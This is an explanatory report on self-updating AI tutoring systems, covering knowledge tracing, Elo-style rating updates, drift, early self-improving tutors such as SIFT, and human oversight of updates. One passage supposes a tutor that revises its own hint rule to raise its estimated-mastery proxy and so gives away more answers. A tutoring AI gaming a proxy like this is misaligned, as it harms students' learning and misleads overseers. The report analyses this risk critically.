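# Whether AI tutoring systems should update themselves, and under what oversight

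## The parts of a tutoring system and what self-updating means

An AI tutoring system is software that gives students problems, checks their answers, offers hints or explanations, and chooses what they work on next. Some tutors check algebra step by step against hand-written rules. Others hold a conversation through a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The audience can be very large. *How Duolingo's AI Learns What You Need to Learn*, an IEEE Spectrum article by three people who built that AI, reports that the language-learning app had more than 50 million active learners in early 2023 and that they completed about a billion exercises a day.

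After a tutoring system is released, its makers can revise it, and the software can also change parts of itself. For example, it can use students' answers to recalculate how hard its problems are, reword an explanation, or alter the rule for giving hints. Here, a *self-update* means a lasting change to a deployed system's rules, parameters or content that the system itself proposes or makes, and that affects later students. Whether tutors should make such changes, and who should oversee them, depends a good deal on which part changes.

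### One wrong answer, followed through a tutor

Take a ten-year-old who meets 1/4 + 1/2 and types 2/6. Gabriel, Coché and colleagues (2013), in *A componential view of children's difficulties in learning fractions*, a study of 439 Belgian pupils, give this very sum as a typical error. The pupil treats numerators and denominators as separate whole numbers and adds each pair. (The result is a third, which is less than the half the pupil started with.)

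The tutor recognises the error using its *knowledge base*, which stores problems, explanations, reference texts and records of common errors. A record for this error might pair the pattern "added the tops, added the bottoms" with a message that quarters and halves are pieces of different sizes. *New Potentials for Data-Driven Intelligent Tutoring System Development and Optimization* (Koedinger, Brunskill and colleagues, 2013) describes an algebra tutor that uses the same kind of record. When a student expands a(bx + c) into abx + c, the tutor shows a stored reminder to multiply c by a as well.

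The answer also changes the *student model*, the system's running estimate of what a student knows. In many tutors this is one probability per skill. A common method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, computes it from four numbers: the chances that a student knows the skill at the outset, learns it at each practice opportunity, slips (answers wrong despite knowing it) or guesses correctly without knowing it. Suppose the current estimate for adding unlike fractions is 45%, with a slip rate of 10%, a guess rate of 20% and a learning rate of 15%. The student could have known the skill and slipped (0.45 × 0.10 = 0.045), or not known it and failed to guess correctly (0.55 × 0.80 = 0.44). The first case makes up about 9% of the total. Allowing for the 15% chance that a student who didn't know the skill learned it from the attempt, the new estimate is about 23%.

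The *teaching policy* is the rule that chooses the next problem, hint or explanation. VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* separates an inner loop, which runs at each step a student takes and can give feedback and hints, from an outer loop, which runs once per task and selects the next one. The policy governs both. In *From Untamed Black Box to Interpretable Pedagogical Orchestration*, Kadir (2026) built a mathematics tutor with explicit policy rules: no hint before an attempt, a cap on hints, three strengths of hint, and a new problem once estimated mastery passes 95%. After one failed attempt, with estimated mastery at 23%, such a policy would probably choose a small hint.

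In a conversational tutor, the *base model*, a general language model that runs under written instructions, then puts the hint into words. Kadir's system gives it an ordered list of decisions and tells it to phrase them in one reply without altering them. *An Educator-Guided LLM Pedagogical Agent for Scaffolded Feedback in Conceptual Database Design* (2026) describes a tutor that likewise leaves the language model unchanged and sets external limits on what help it may give at each stage. The model can still overstep those limits, so the system logs each reply for later review.

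Many tutors don't have such clearly separate parts. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, coded 88 studies of language-model tutors and found an explicit student model in only 20, of which 14 used it to choose a later action. These are research systems, and commercial products may differ. The separation matters for updating because it lets an engineer revise the hint rule and leave the rest alone, whereas if a single set of instructions does everything, adding a sentence to it or changing the base model can alter the diagnosis, the hints and the tone all at once.

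The last part is the measure used to judge success. For this pupil it could be the next practice answer, the mastery estimate at the end of the session, or the same sum on paper three weeks later, and these can give different results. A mastery estimate of this sort is a *proxy measure*, a quantity that is easy to record, such as practice scores, and that stands in for lasting learning. Kadir ran 2,400 simulations with artificial students to compare the rule-based tutor with one that left every decision to the language model. The second tutor produced a larger rise in estimated mastery, 0.70 against 0.40, but gave 6.8 hints per dialogue against 0.44. No children took part, so the result cannot show which tutor teaches better, but it does show that estimated mastery can rise along with the amount of help. A system that revised its own hint rule to raise this estimate could well end up giving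 away more answers.

### Adaptation and self-update

When the estimate falls to 23% and the tutor offers an easier sum, the tutor has not changed. A classmate with the same record would get the same sum. This is *adaptation*, a different response to a student under unchanged rules. Koedinger and colleagues point out that early forms of knowledge tracing update the estimate from each student's answers but use the same parameters for everyone.

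Now suppose the software processes a term's answers and raises the slip rate from 10% to 30%. This is a self-update, and the same wrong answer now leaves the estimate at about 35% instead of 23% for every later student who gives it. The software also updates itself if it sets a new cap on hints for all pupils, or writes a new explanation of common denominators and stores it for future classes. It is only adapting when it gives a second, stronger hint to a pupil who is still stuck, or picks an existing explanation to suit one pupil.

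Researchers usually use other terms for this distinction. Pelánek, in *Adaptive, Intelligent, and Personalized*, a survey of the field's terminology, distinguishes adaptivity within a problem, adaptivity between problems, and "adapting the system", which means adding or removing items and skills or changing the settings of algorithms over days or months. He notes that software can adapt the system alone, though a human often supervises. Carnegie Mellon University's *Adapting the Digital Tutor* calls this the "design loop", in which human designers use data about learners to make a new version. Aleven (2015), in *A is for Adaptivity, but What is Adaptivity?*, uses the term more broadly and counts a system as more adaptive the better its designers understood their learners. In this report, "adaptation" has a narrower meaning, and a new version that designers conceive and build themselves is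 not a self-update, however much student data they used.

A tutor that keeps a long-term record of each student is hard to classify. *IntelliCode* (David and Ghosh, 2025) describes a programming tutor that keeps a versioned record of each learner's estimated mastery, misconceptions and review schedule. The software writes this lasting record, but the record affects only the learner it describes, so it counts as adaptation. That would change if the system pooled its records, for instance by adding one learner's misconception to the list of common errors used for everyone. A mistaken entry in a single learner's record could still harm that student for months.

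Software that recalculates an exercise's difficulty rating every night for all learners is updating itself, even though the change looks routine. The first version of Duolingo's Birdbrain, a model that predicts whether a given learner will get a given exercise right, worked this way. Each answer changed two estimates, much as a chess result changes both players' ratings. A wrong answer lowered the estimate of the learner's ability and raised the estimate of the exercise's difficulty. The change to the learner's estimate is adaptation, while the change to the exercise's estimate is a self-update because it also applies to the next learner. Duolingo has described the model as one that "learns both from and about you". The first version also calculated difficulty by adding up the contributions of features such as exercise type and vocabulary, so one person's error could shift the ratings of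 other exercises containing the same word.

The formula stayed fixed and only its outputs, the ratings, changed, which makes such an update far more predictable than a rewritten hint rule. But the ratings are parameters that affect later students, and errors in them can build up over many nights even if the formula stays the same.

### The five steps of an update

Every update has five steps, though some may be skipped: proposing a change, building it, testing it, approving it and releasing it to students. For the fractions pupil, the proposal might be to add an explanation for answers like 2/6 because they are common. Building the change means writing the explanation, and testing it means checking that it is correct and that it helps. Approving it means deciding that the evidence is good enough to release it. Software can do some of these steps alone and leave others to people.

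Koedinger and colleagues report on a program that searches for better ways to divide a subject into skills. It splits a skill in two and checks whether the new division predicts past students' answers more accurately. In one set of geometry data, it found that working back from a circle's area to its radius is a separate skill. Students got 54% of such steps right, against 80% when they worked forwards to an area, and practice in one direction did not carry over to the other. Human analysts had not directly anticipated this. Predictions improved only slightly overall, but the finding pointed to specific changes, such as separate mastery requirements and hints about the square root. The program had proposed a new skill model, built it and tested it on old data, but people still had to use it to improve the tutor.

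Birdbrain went much further, recalculating its ratings every night and putting them to use, and its builders don't mention anyone approving each night's numbers. Changes to the mechanism itself were not autonomous, and the builders handled them much more carefully. They first ran Birdbrain in "shadow mode", logging its predictions without using them to choose exercises, then switched it on for a fraction of learners and compared them with a control group. The second version also went through controlled tests before it fully replaced the first in May 2022.

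Content can be divided in a similar way. Duolingo has described how its teaching experts use a language model to generate lesson material, which automates much of the work while keeping people involved. *CogEvo-Edu* (2025), a research design with several cooperating software agents, goes further and uses a "value function", a formula that assigns scores, to control how its knowledge base evolves. Holstein, Aleven and Rummel observe in *A Conceptual Framework for Human–AI Hybrid Adaptivity in Education* that even everyday adaptation is often produced jointly by software and teachers or classmates.

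The statement "this tutor is allowed to self-update" is close to meaningless until someone specifies which steps the software may take itself. It could mean that the software suggests changes, which people then build and check. It could mean that the software writes and tests a change, such as a new fractions explanation, and waits for approval. It could also mean that the software releases changes without approval for each one, within limits a person set beforehand, such as a maximum nightly change in a difficulty rating. On the loosest reading, pupils receive whatever the software produces, and staff find out only if they check afterwards.

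### Going out of date and getting worse

*Drift* is a gradual loss of fit between a system and its students, curriculum or purpose, and it can happen without any update. If schools begin to teach fractions with unlike denominators a year earlier, the difficulty ratings the software computed from eleven-year-olds will no longer fit the ten-year-olds who are now given the problem.

A *silent regression* is a loss of quality that an update causes without raising an error, and that nobody notices at first. Suppose the software rewrites the hint for 1/4 + 1/2 and the new wording happens to include the answer, "three quarters". Nothing crashes and practice scores go up, but pupils stop working out the common denominator.

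A *release gate* consists of the tests and approvals an update must pass before students receive it. For this hint, an automatic check that no hint contains the answer, followed by a teacher's approval, would probably have been enough. *Rollback* means returning a system to an earlier version, here last week's hint. It fixes the software but doesn't correct the practice students have already done. It is harder with ratings that have changed every night since the mistake, because good and bad changes are by then mixed together.

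A tutor that is never updated goes out of date and keeps whatever errors it started with, but one that changes may get worse without anyone noticing. Koedinger and colleagues describe an analysis by Lee and Brunskill of more than 200 students on ASSISTments, an online homework and tutoring platform, which compared one set of knowledge-tracing parameters for everybody with parameters fitted to each student. Under the common set, more than 20% of students could expect at least twice as much practice as their own parameters called for. Another 17% would have moved on with a true mastery probability of 60% or less, when the tutor's estimate was 95%. These are calculations from past data, and the misfit comes from differences between students, not from the passage of time. But a tutor that nobody revises will keep making such errors, and drift adds to them.

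Birdbrain illustrates the opposite risk. Its first version received data only from completed lessons, and learners abandoned roughly 20% of the lessons they started. The builders suspected that many quit when they reached especially hard material. If so, the ratings would have tended to understate the difficulty of those exercises night after night, without producing an error message. The builders corrected this in the second version by collecting data throughout each lesson. The first version had done well in its controlled tests, which measured engagement by time spent on tasks in the app and learning by how quickly people advanced to harder material.

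## Early tutors built to improve themselves

Birdbrain's nightly update changed only difficulty ratings. Decades earlier, a few researchers had built tutors that could change more, including the solutions they showed students and their teaching rules. These systems were small, and each covered one branch of mathematics. Their update loops are simple enough to trace from the evidence that triggered a change to the change's effect on later students.

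### Copying a student's shorter solution

*Self-Optimizing Computer-Assisted Tutoring* (Kimball, 1973) describes a tutor at Stanford University for calculus students learning integration. Teachers seldom present integration as a fixed procedure. A student picks a technique, such as substituting a new variable, to turn the integral into a different one, and repeats this until the result is simple enough to look up. The tutor offered a list of 14 moves, including guessing the answer and giving up. It did the algebra itself, so the student's main task was to choose good moves.

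The tutor relied on an archive of 73 problems with outline solutions and never worked out solutions itself. When a student asked which technique to try, the software looked up how often the archived solutions used each technique on that type of integral and suggested the most common one.

The software updated its archive whenever a student solved an archived problem in fewer steps than the stored solution. It replaced the stored outline with the student's and recalculated the frequencies. Every later student received hints based on the new frequencies, and nobody reviewed the change first. In one recorded session, a student took three steps to solve the integral of x log x because she began with a substitution that didn't help. The stored solution took two steps, so the archive stayed the same.

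Because the software did the algebra, a shorter solution was very likely correct. Kimball also barred from the archive any solution in which the student gave up or, except on the simplest problems, relied on guessing. Otherwise, he noted, a "sufficiently brilliant (or devious) student" could have filled the archive with one-step guesses.

Fifteen volunteers used the tutor over about three weeks and worked 284 problems. Seven of them shortened 18 of the 73 stored solutions, and some of the seven otherwise seemed among the weakest at integration. This surprised Kimball, who considered himself an expert. One of the new methods applies to (x² + 2x + 5)/(x − 4). He would have divided the polynomials or split the fraction into three, but substituting u = x − 4 is shorter. It gives u + 10 + 29/u, which a student can integrate on sight. The average solution for integrals of this type fell from 6.8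 steps to 5.4.

Three of the 11 problem types got worse, by 0.1 to 0.15 of a step. Kimball describes this as a trade-off between categories. It probably arose because the tutor pooled its statistics across problems, so learning a better route through one integral could slightly worsen its advice on others.

The archive's integration solutions clearly improved, but there is much weaker evidence that the tutor got better at teaching. Students at first took about 0.9 more steps per problem than the tutor's solutions, and the gap shrank by about 0.1 with each problem they worked. There was no control group, and Kimball himself asked how much of the gain came from getting used to the program. He also reports no comparison between students who had the original archive and students who had the revised one, which would show whether the updates helped them. He did learn a new method from the updates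 himself. A designer could have gathered the same student solutions and decided which to adopt, which is close to what the education researcher Ryan Baker later recommended for tutors in general.

### Changing the rules of teaching

Software can immediately check a solution's correctness and length, but not whether a teaching rule works, because a rule that helps one student may do nothing for another.

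*Self-Improving Teaching Systems* (O'Shea, 1979) describes a tutor for quadratic equations that attempted this harder kind of update. The tutor's teaching policy was a set of if-then rules, and a second component made experimental changes to them. It chose the changes from a stored list of assertions about which change might serve which goal, such as better test scores or shorter lessons. It then tried a change on students and used statistics from their sessions to evaluate it. Because the experiment was part of the update loop, the software could adopt a rule without anyone having shown beforehand that it worked. But the designer had supplied both the list of possible changes and the goals. Such goals can conflict, since a rule that shortens lessons may also lower scores, and someone has to decide how to balance them.

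PROTO-TEG, Dillenbourg's geometry tutor, kept its teaching strategies fixed and tried to learn when to use each one. *The design of a self-improving tutor* (1989) explains that each time the software used a strategy, it recorded the state of the student model and whether the strategy was effective. It then looked for features that distinguished the successes from the failures. For instance, if asking for a counterexample worked with students who knew the definition of a parallelogram and failed with those who didn't, the software could make knowledge of the definition a condition for using that strategy.

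In an experiment, PROTO-TEG found conditions for five of its nine strategies, but students did no better as a result. This is the most useful finding from any of the early systems because it shows that software can learn from its records without teaching any better, a distinction that could easily be lost in a progress report.

There are several possible reasons. The strategies may have differed too little for the choice to matter, or the student model may have left out whatever made them work. The conditions may also have been accidents of a small sample, and it is easy to underestimate how often that happens. Imagine that a tutor has used a strategy six times and that its student model holds twenty yes-or-no entries, none of which has any bearing on whether the strategy works. If each entry is equally likely to be yes or no, and they are independent of one another, there is a 47% chance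 that at least one of them will separate the successes from the failures perfectly. The software would then have a tidy rule with nothing behind it. (These numbers are invented, but any system that searches many features for a pattern in a few cases has this problem.)

### SIFT and the pizza problem

The Self-Improving Fractions Tutor, or SIFT, went further and wrote new teaching rules. Gutstein's *Learning from Students to Improve an Intelligent Tutoring System* describes the system, which he developed at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in the early 1990s. He had taught mathematics for seven years and based SIFT's learning methods partly on about 50 transcripts of an expert tutor, Nancy Mack, teaching fractions to children.

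In one transcript, Mack asks a child to imagine getting a pizza cut into four pieces and to say how much he gets. She wants "four fourths", but he answers "1/4". She asks twice more, with stronger hints, and he still can't do it. Then she splits the question in two. She asks how much one piece is, and he says a quarter. She asks how much he would have if he got all four, and he says four fourths. He then answers correctly for pizzas cut into five and eight pieces.

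SIFT's original rules covered only the first half of this exchange. They repeated a problem with stronger hints up to a limit and then gave up. When SIFT reviewed a session and found that a student had reached the limit, it generated four hypotheses about the cause:

- the student had forgotten the prerequisite taught longest ago;
- the student had never properly learned the one taught most recently;
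- the student was weak on whichever prerequisite had the lowest rating in the student model;
- the student needed the problem in parts.

Each hypothesis became a rule for what to do next time. In this example, the most recently taught prerequisite was also the lowest-rated one, so those two hypotheses produced the same rule, and SIFT stored it once. Splitting the problem took a chain of three rules. The first is to ask for the size of one piece, the second is to ask what four such pieces make, and the third is to return to the original question if the student has answered both. That left three new alternatives to the original rule.

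SIFT began by treating the alternative rules as equally likely to be right and tried each new one at least once. If a student solved the problem that a rule produced, that rule's probability went up and the others' went down. A failure had the opposite effect. The calculation used Dempster–Shafer theory, which extends ordinary probability so that a group of hypotheses, such as "some prerequisite is weak", can be given weight without dividing that weight among them.

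In a simplified example, four rules start at 25% each and a success counts as evidence of strength 0.4 (an invented figure). When one rule succeeds, the method multiplies the other three probabilities by 0.6 and rescales all four to add up to 100%. The successful rule rises to about 36% and each of the others falls to about 21%. One failure of the same strength would cancel the gain. Ignoring the other rules' results, a rule would need 12 more successes than failures to reach 99%, the point at which SIFT stopped adjusting that set of probabilities.

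SIFT taught only simulated students, which were small programs of one to seventeen rules that solved problems, made errors and sometimes learned. Gutstein acknowledged this and wrote that the best measure would probably be how well human students learned. For the pizza test, he made two kinds of simulated student. One kind could solve the problem only after a tutor had split it in the way Mack did, and the other only after extra practice on a prerequisite. SIFT taught both kinds together. It settled on rules for the first kind after an average of 24 students (over 25 trials) and for the second after an average of 46 (over 11 trials).

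These are large numbers for one type of problem. A teacher with a class of thirty might wait more than a year for SIFT to settle on rules for it, and real children vary in far more than two ways. SIFT also settled on the wrong rules in two of the 25 trials for the first kind of student. Both times, the simulated students had a 50% chance of solving the problem after the right preparation, which would not be unusual among real students. These errors also mean that a rule's 99% probability did not amount to a 1% chance of error.

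Random failures also led SIFT to write unsuitable rules. In one test, students had a 10% chance of getting the problem wrong even after suitable practice. After such a failure, SIFT wrote new rules, which led it to write more unsuitable ones. It started with ten rules and typically learned about 60 more, but it used very few of them once it had settled. Anyone approving SIFT's updates one by one would have spent most of their time on rules it would soon stop using.

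The simulations show that the loop can work when one of the hypotheses is true. They can't show how often one would be true with children, because Gutstein wrote both the hypotheses and the simulated students. He acknowledged that the real cause of a failure might not be on his list of hypotheses. For example, SIFT could not have discovered that the wording of the pizza question was the problem.

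### What counted as success

The designers also defined success for their systems, and no update could change that definition. In Kimball's tutor, success meant a shorter solution. He called this a "simple assumption" and suggested alternatives, such as preferring more elegant techniques or keeping separate archives for students who know different numbers of techniques. Separate archives matter because a beginner can't always learn from the shortest solution.

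SIFT could credit a rule when the student solved the problem that the rule produced. This is risky because a rule can earn credit by making problems easy. Students will answer "How big is one piece?" correctly more often than the full pizza question, whether or not it helps them with fractions. Mack's follow-up questions about five and eight pieces were a better test, because the child had to apply the idea without being led through it. A test some weeks later would have been better still, but its result would have been harder to credit to one rule, because the student would have met dozens of problems and hints by then. Later systems that learn a teaching policy from thousands of students have more data, but they still have to work out which action to credit.

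Kimball planned to test whether his tutor could recover from bad material by planting one or two "doctored" solutions in the archive and seeing whether students would improve on them. He overlooked this in the rush to get the experiment running. Recovery would have worked well for solutions that were too long. A short but confusing solution would have been much harder to remove, because only a still shorter one could replace it. The tutor also discarded the old outline whenever it accepted a new one, so a rollback would have needed a separate copy of the archive.

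## Updating the estimate of what a student knows

SIFT wrote new teaching rules, but a more ordinary self-update leaves the rules alone and recalculates a few numbers in the student model. *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time* (Levin, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes Bayesian knowledge tracing as a model that companies refit easily and often. The recalculated numbers determine how many problems each student has to do.

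### Four numbers and a threshold

Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson introduced in the 1990s, assumes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't. Call the current probability that the student knows it L, the slip rate S, the guess rate G and the learning rate T. After each answer, the tutor first revises L to a new value, E:

- after a correct answer, E = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]
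- after a wrong answer, E = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

It then allows for the chance that the student learned the skill from the attempt, which makes the next L equal to E + (1 − E)T. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (Lee, Frenk and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer formula in which students can also forget. Setting forgetting to zero reduces it to the formula above.

The tutor stops giving problems on a skill once L reaches a threshold. In MATHia, a school mathematics tutor made by Carnegie Learning, the threshold is 0.95.

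Suppose L starts at 0.5, with a slip rate of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1. If the guess rate is 0.2, one correct answer gives E = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82, and the learning step raises this to 0.84. A second correct answer takes the estimate past the threshold. With a guess rate of 0.4, a correct answer is weaker evidence, and the same student needs four correct answers to pass the threshold.

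| Correct answers in a row | Estimate if guess rate is 0.2 | Estimate if guess rate is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 84% | 72% |
| 2 | 96% (mastered) | 87% |
| 3 | | 94% |
| 4 | | 98% (mastered) |

So a refit that raises the guess rate from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the practice for every student who makes no mistakes, and a refit in the other direction halves it. Students who make mistakes are also affected, though their practice doesn't always double. A student who gets the second problem wrong and the rest right finishes after four problems at a guess rate of 0.2 and after six at 0.4.

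Either change could be correct. If a publisher replaces typed answers with multiple choice, guessing gets easier, and a tutor that keeps the old rate of 0.2 when the true rate is 0.4 will pass students too soon. In the table, the true probability of mastery after two correct answers is 87%, so 13% of the students who pass at that point don't know the skill. If the refit is wrong and the true rate is still 0.2, each student does two unnecessary problems per skill, or 120 over a course of 60 skills. An engineer who approves "guess rate: 0.2 to 0.4" can easily miss these effects. It would be better to show the change as the number of problems a typical student must now complete.

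### Revising the numbers after every answer

Refitting a knowledge-tracing model usually uses a batch of stored answers, so someone could review the new numbers before they reach students. Elo-style updating, named after the inventor of the chess rating system, can run after each answer, which leaves no time for that review. Duolingo's Birdbrain ran a version of it nightly.

The simplest form of the update uses an ability rating a for each student and a difficulty rating d for each exercise. The predicted chance of a correct answer is p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)). After the student answers, the software sets r to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, then adds K(r − p) to the student's rating and subtracts the same amount from the exercise's. The designers choose the step size, K.

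Take a student rated 0.5 who meets an exercise rated 0, so that p is 62%. With K at 0.3, a wrong answer lowers the student to 0.31 and raises the exercise to 0.19. For the next student rated 0.5, the predicted chance of success on that exercise is now 58%, only because somebody else got it wrong. A K of 0.03 would have left the prediction at almost 62%. The smaller step protects students from one another's accidents, but it also makes the ratings slow to respond to a real change. If an exercise that students get right about half the time has a wrong rating, the smaller step needs around 90 answers to remove half of the error, while the larger one needs about nine. (These figures assume that the students' own ratings are accurate.)

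Students who practise improve faster than their ratings rise, so they succeed slightly more often than the formula predicts. After each unexpected success, the formula raises the student's rating and lowers the exercise's difficulty rating, which makes the exercise look easier than it is. When beginners fail the exercise, its rating goes back up. The level at which the rating settles depends on the mix of beginners and experienced students, which can change with the school calendar.

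Since nobody could approve updates like these one at a time, a person can instead approve the formula, the value of K, and a limit on how far any rating may move in a week.

### How student models age

The simplest way to avoid bad refits is never to refit. Whether that is acceptable depends on how quickly the old parameters become inaccurate, and data from one large platform now provide decent evidence on this.

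Lee, Croteau and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Tracing Over Time*, used ASSISTments records from the four school years from 2018–19 to 2021–22. They drew ten samples of 25,000 assignments from each year, fitted a knowledge tracing model to one year's data and predicted answers in the others. They scored predictions by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The model fitted to 2019–20 scored 0.729 on answers from 2020–21 and 0.714 on answers from 2021–22. A model fitted to 2020–21 scored 0.734 on the 2021–22 answers, so refitting after a year would have raised AUC by 0.02.

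The pandemic was a harder test because the number of students in the filtered data rose from about 48,000 in 2019–20 to 190,000 a year later, and many were new to online work. On answers given after 12 March 2020, a model fitted to earlier data scored 0.727, against 0.749 for one fitted to the later period. The older model had scored 0.732 on its own period, so its score had barely fallen. Refitting it would have improved its predictions, but a company watching only for a falling score would probably not have noticed.

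Newer models seem to lose accuracy faster. Lee, Frenk and colleagues extended the comparison to five school years, 2019–20 to 2023–24, and to other methods, including neural networks. *Concept Drift Detection for Knowledge Tracing* (Lee and Heffernan, 2025), an earlier report of the same work, identifies the platform as ASSISTments. The most accurate model on fresh data used attention, a technique from modern language models, to weigh a student's past answers to individual exercises. It lost about 0.17 of AUC over four years. Knowledge tracing, which has about 2,000 adjustable numbers to the attention model's 12 million, lost between 0.03 and 0.05 (the figure differs between passages of the paper). On the paper's fitted trend lines, the attention model starts 0.08 ahead and loses that lead in about two years.

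Size alone doesn't explain this, since a different neural network with 734,000 parameters held up better than an attention model with 263,000. Lee and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that attention picks up long-range patterns that later change, such as the order in which a curriculum teaches skills. They advise using the complex models where data are plentiful and someone will refit them every two or three years, and the simpler ones elsewhere. This seems right, and it means that choosing a more accurate student model can commit a company to updating it regularly.

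AUC is an awkward measure here, however, because it depends only on the order of the predictions. If every prediction drifted upwards together, AUC would stay the same, but students would reach the 0.95 threshold too early. The 2025 comparison also used log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions, and this worsened for every model too. Neither study measured whether students taught with an old model learned less.

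Other parts of a student model can fail much worse. Many tutors include a detector for "gaming the system", getting through problems by guessing rapidly or clicking through hints until the answer appears. Levin and colleagues trained detectors on 18,737 labelled extracts of 2005–06 data from Carnegie Learning's algebra tutor and tested them on 594 extracts of 2021 data from its successor, MATHia. The scores are again AUC, rounded to two decimal places.

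| Method | Trained and tested on 2005 data | Trained and tested on 2021 data | Trained on 2005, tested on 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Neural network | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| XGBoost | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.33 |

The decision tree, the oldest and simplest method, barely changed. The random forest fell to the level of chance. XGBoost, a newer method that combines many decision trees, did worse than chance, so it tended to rate honest work as more suspicious than gaming. Only 31 of the 2021 extracts contained gaming, so the exact figures are uncertain, but XGBoost's fall from 0.76 to 0.33 is too large to be explained by the small number of cases.

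Over those sixteen years, the students may have changed less than the software. In 2005 the tutor counted any request for a hint on a first attempt as an error. By 2021 it did so only for the last hint, which gives the answer. Carnegie Learning had also expanded the list of errors that the tutor recognises, so the same wrong answer could fall into a different category. Levin and colleagues can't separate these causes, but the possibility matters for self-updating because a change to one component may break another that nobody changed. Huang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Using latent variable models to make gaming-the-system detection robust to context variations*, found a similar problem without a gap of many years. They applied a previously validated detector across the conditions of experiments with an algebra tutor, and the gaming it detected was no longer associated with lower learning.

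Refitting a gaming detector is also much harder to automate. Knowledge tracing predicts whether the next answer will be right, and the log soon contains that answer, but it doesn't record whether a student was gaming. Two people had to read extracts and agree on what they saw before one of them labelled the 2021 set. Because only the detector needs this human labelling, a company could fully automate the knowledge-tracing refit and let the detector become less accurate.

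### What an automatic refit can get wrong

To refit knowledge tracing, a program looks for the four parameter values that make the recorded answers most probable. But Beck and Chang (2007) argued in *Identifiability* that infinitely many sets of values can give identical predictions of students' answers but different estimates of what the students know.

Averaged over a class, knowledge tracing predicts that the proportion of correct answers on attempt n is (1 − S) − (1 − S − G)(1 − L)(1 − T)^(n−1), where L is the starting estimate. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model* points out that this curve has three parameters although the model has four, so the guess rate G and the starting estimate L can compensate for each other. In the earlier example, a starting estimate of 0.5 and a guess rate of 0.2 lead the model to predict 55% correct on the first attempt, 58.5% on the second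 and 62% on the third. It predicts the same percentages with a starting estimate of 0.3 and a guess rate of 0.4. But the model declares mastery after two correct answers with the first pair of values and after four with the second.

Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, replied that under mild conditions the data do determine a single set of numbers, so this isn't a true identifiability problem. They are right if the program uses each student's sequence of answers. Under the first set of numbers, 79% of the students who get the first problem right will also get the second right, compared with 67% under the other set. That difference is obvious with thousands of students. But in a class of 30, only 16 or 17 students would get the first problem right, and about 13 of them would get the second right under the first set, compared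 with about 11 under the other. Longer sequences would help, but a program that refits rarely used skills every night on little data could still switch between the two sets and change the required practice each time.

More data won't fix a model that assumes all students learn at the same rate. In *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2019) simulated slow learners, who had a 5% chance of learning the skill at each attempt, and fast learners, who had a 30% chance. They fitted one model to a mixture of 200 students. The best-fitting learning rate was 9.6%, which describes neither group. They then used this model to decide when 5,000 students of each kind could stop practising. Of the slow learners, 5.5% stopped without learning the skill, compared with 0.3% of the fast learners.

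A 95% threshold is meant to allow about 5% of such failures. The overall rate here was 2.9% across two groups of equal size, so an automatic check of the average would easily have passed the model. With the correct parameters for each group, the simulated rates were 3.0% and 2.0%. The gap is small in absolute terms and the students were artificial, but Corbett and Anderson had already seen the same pattern in real students when they introduced the method: those who made many errors got too little practice, and those who made few got too much.

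Fitting the groups separately helps only if the model has the right form. In a second simulation, students improved a little with each attempt, but knowledge tracing assumes they go from not knowing to knowing in one step. The fitted slip rates came out between 41% and 45%, too high to be plausible as a rate of careless mistakes. By the time the tutor declared mastery, slow learners were answering only 49% of problems correctly and fast learners 60%. When each group had its own fitted model, those figures fell slightly, to 45% and 56%. Someone had to replace the equations, because no refit of the four numbers would have solved the problem.

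The tutor's own decisions also determine which answers it collects. Suppose the worked example, with its guess rate of 0.2, accurately describes the students. After two problems, 43% of them have answered both correctly and stop practising. Of the rest, 42% get the third problem right, compared with 62% if everybody had continued. The proportion of correct answers in the tutor's records therefore rises from 55% on the first problem to 58.5% on the second, then falls to 42% on the third. Practice seems to be making students worse, although nobody has forgotten anything. Fitting the model to each student's whole sequence of answers avoids this mistake as long as the model's assumptions hold.

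If a tutor passes students too early, they do no more problems on that skill and so produce no evidence of the error, and no fitting method can make up for the missing answers. Doroudi and Brunskill report that Khan Academy, an online learning platform, required ten correct answers in a row and found from later answers that students who had needed more problems to reach that streak were more likely to miss the next question. A tutor that refits itself could collect similar evidence by giving a small random share of students another problem some weeks after they pass. This would take those students a few minutes, and without it there would be little reason to trust a long series of automatic refits.

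### Redesign by people using the same data

The program described earlier had only proposed splitting circle-area problems into two skills, finding the area and working back to the radius. In *Closing the loop*, Liu and Koedinger (2017) wanted to know whether acting on that proposal would help students. They first asked why the program had split circles and no other shape. The likely reason was that finding a circle's radius from its area requires a square root. If so, students should have the same trouble finding a square's side from its area, but the original data contained no such problems, and only three distinct problems that asked for a circle's radius.

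They checked the idea on newer records from 82 tenth-graders. Students got 89% of circle problems right when they worked forwards and 72% when they worked backwards. For squares the figures were 86% and 59%. Most other calculations showed no such gap, with rectangles an exception. A skill model that split only circles and squares predicted answers slightly better than one that split every shape, with an average error of 0.2809 against 0.2810. The model that split every shape did better on AIC, another common criterion. A program choosing by fit alone could have chosen either model, depending on which criterion its designers had picked.

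The researchers then built two versions of a geometry tutor and randomly assigned 115 students at a high school near Pittsburgh to use one of them. The new version tracked the backward skill separately for circles and squares, mentioned the square root in its first hint and drew attention to it on screen. Among the 91 students who completed the study, those with the new version went from about 64% at the start to 85% on the final test, and those with the old version went from about 58% to 73%. The difference in final scores remained statistically significant after adjusting for the starting scores, and came mainly from the problems that needed a square root. Students with the new version had done about 13 of these in the tutor, compared with fewer than 6 in the other group.

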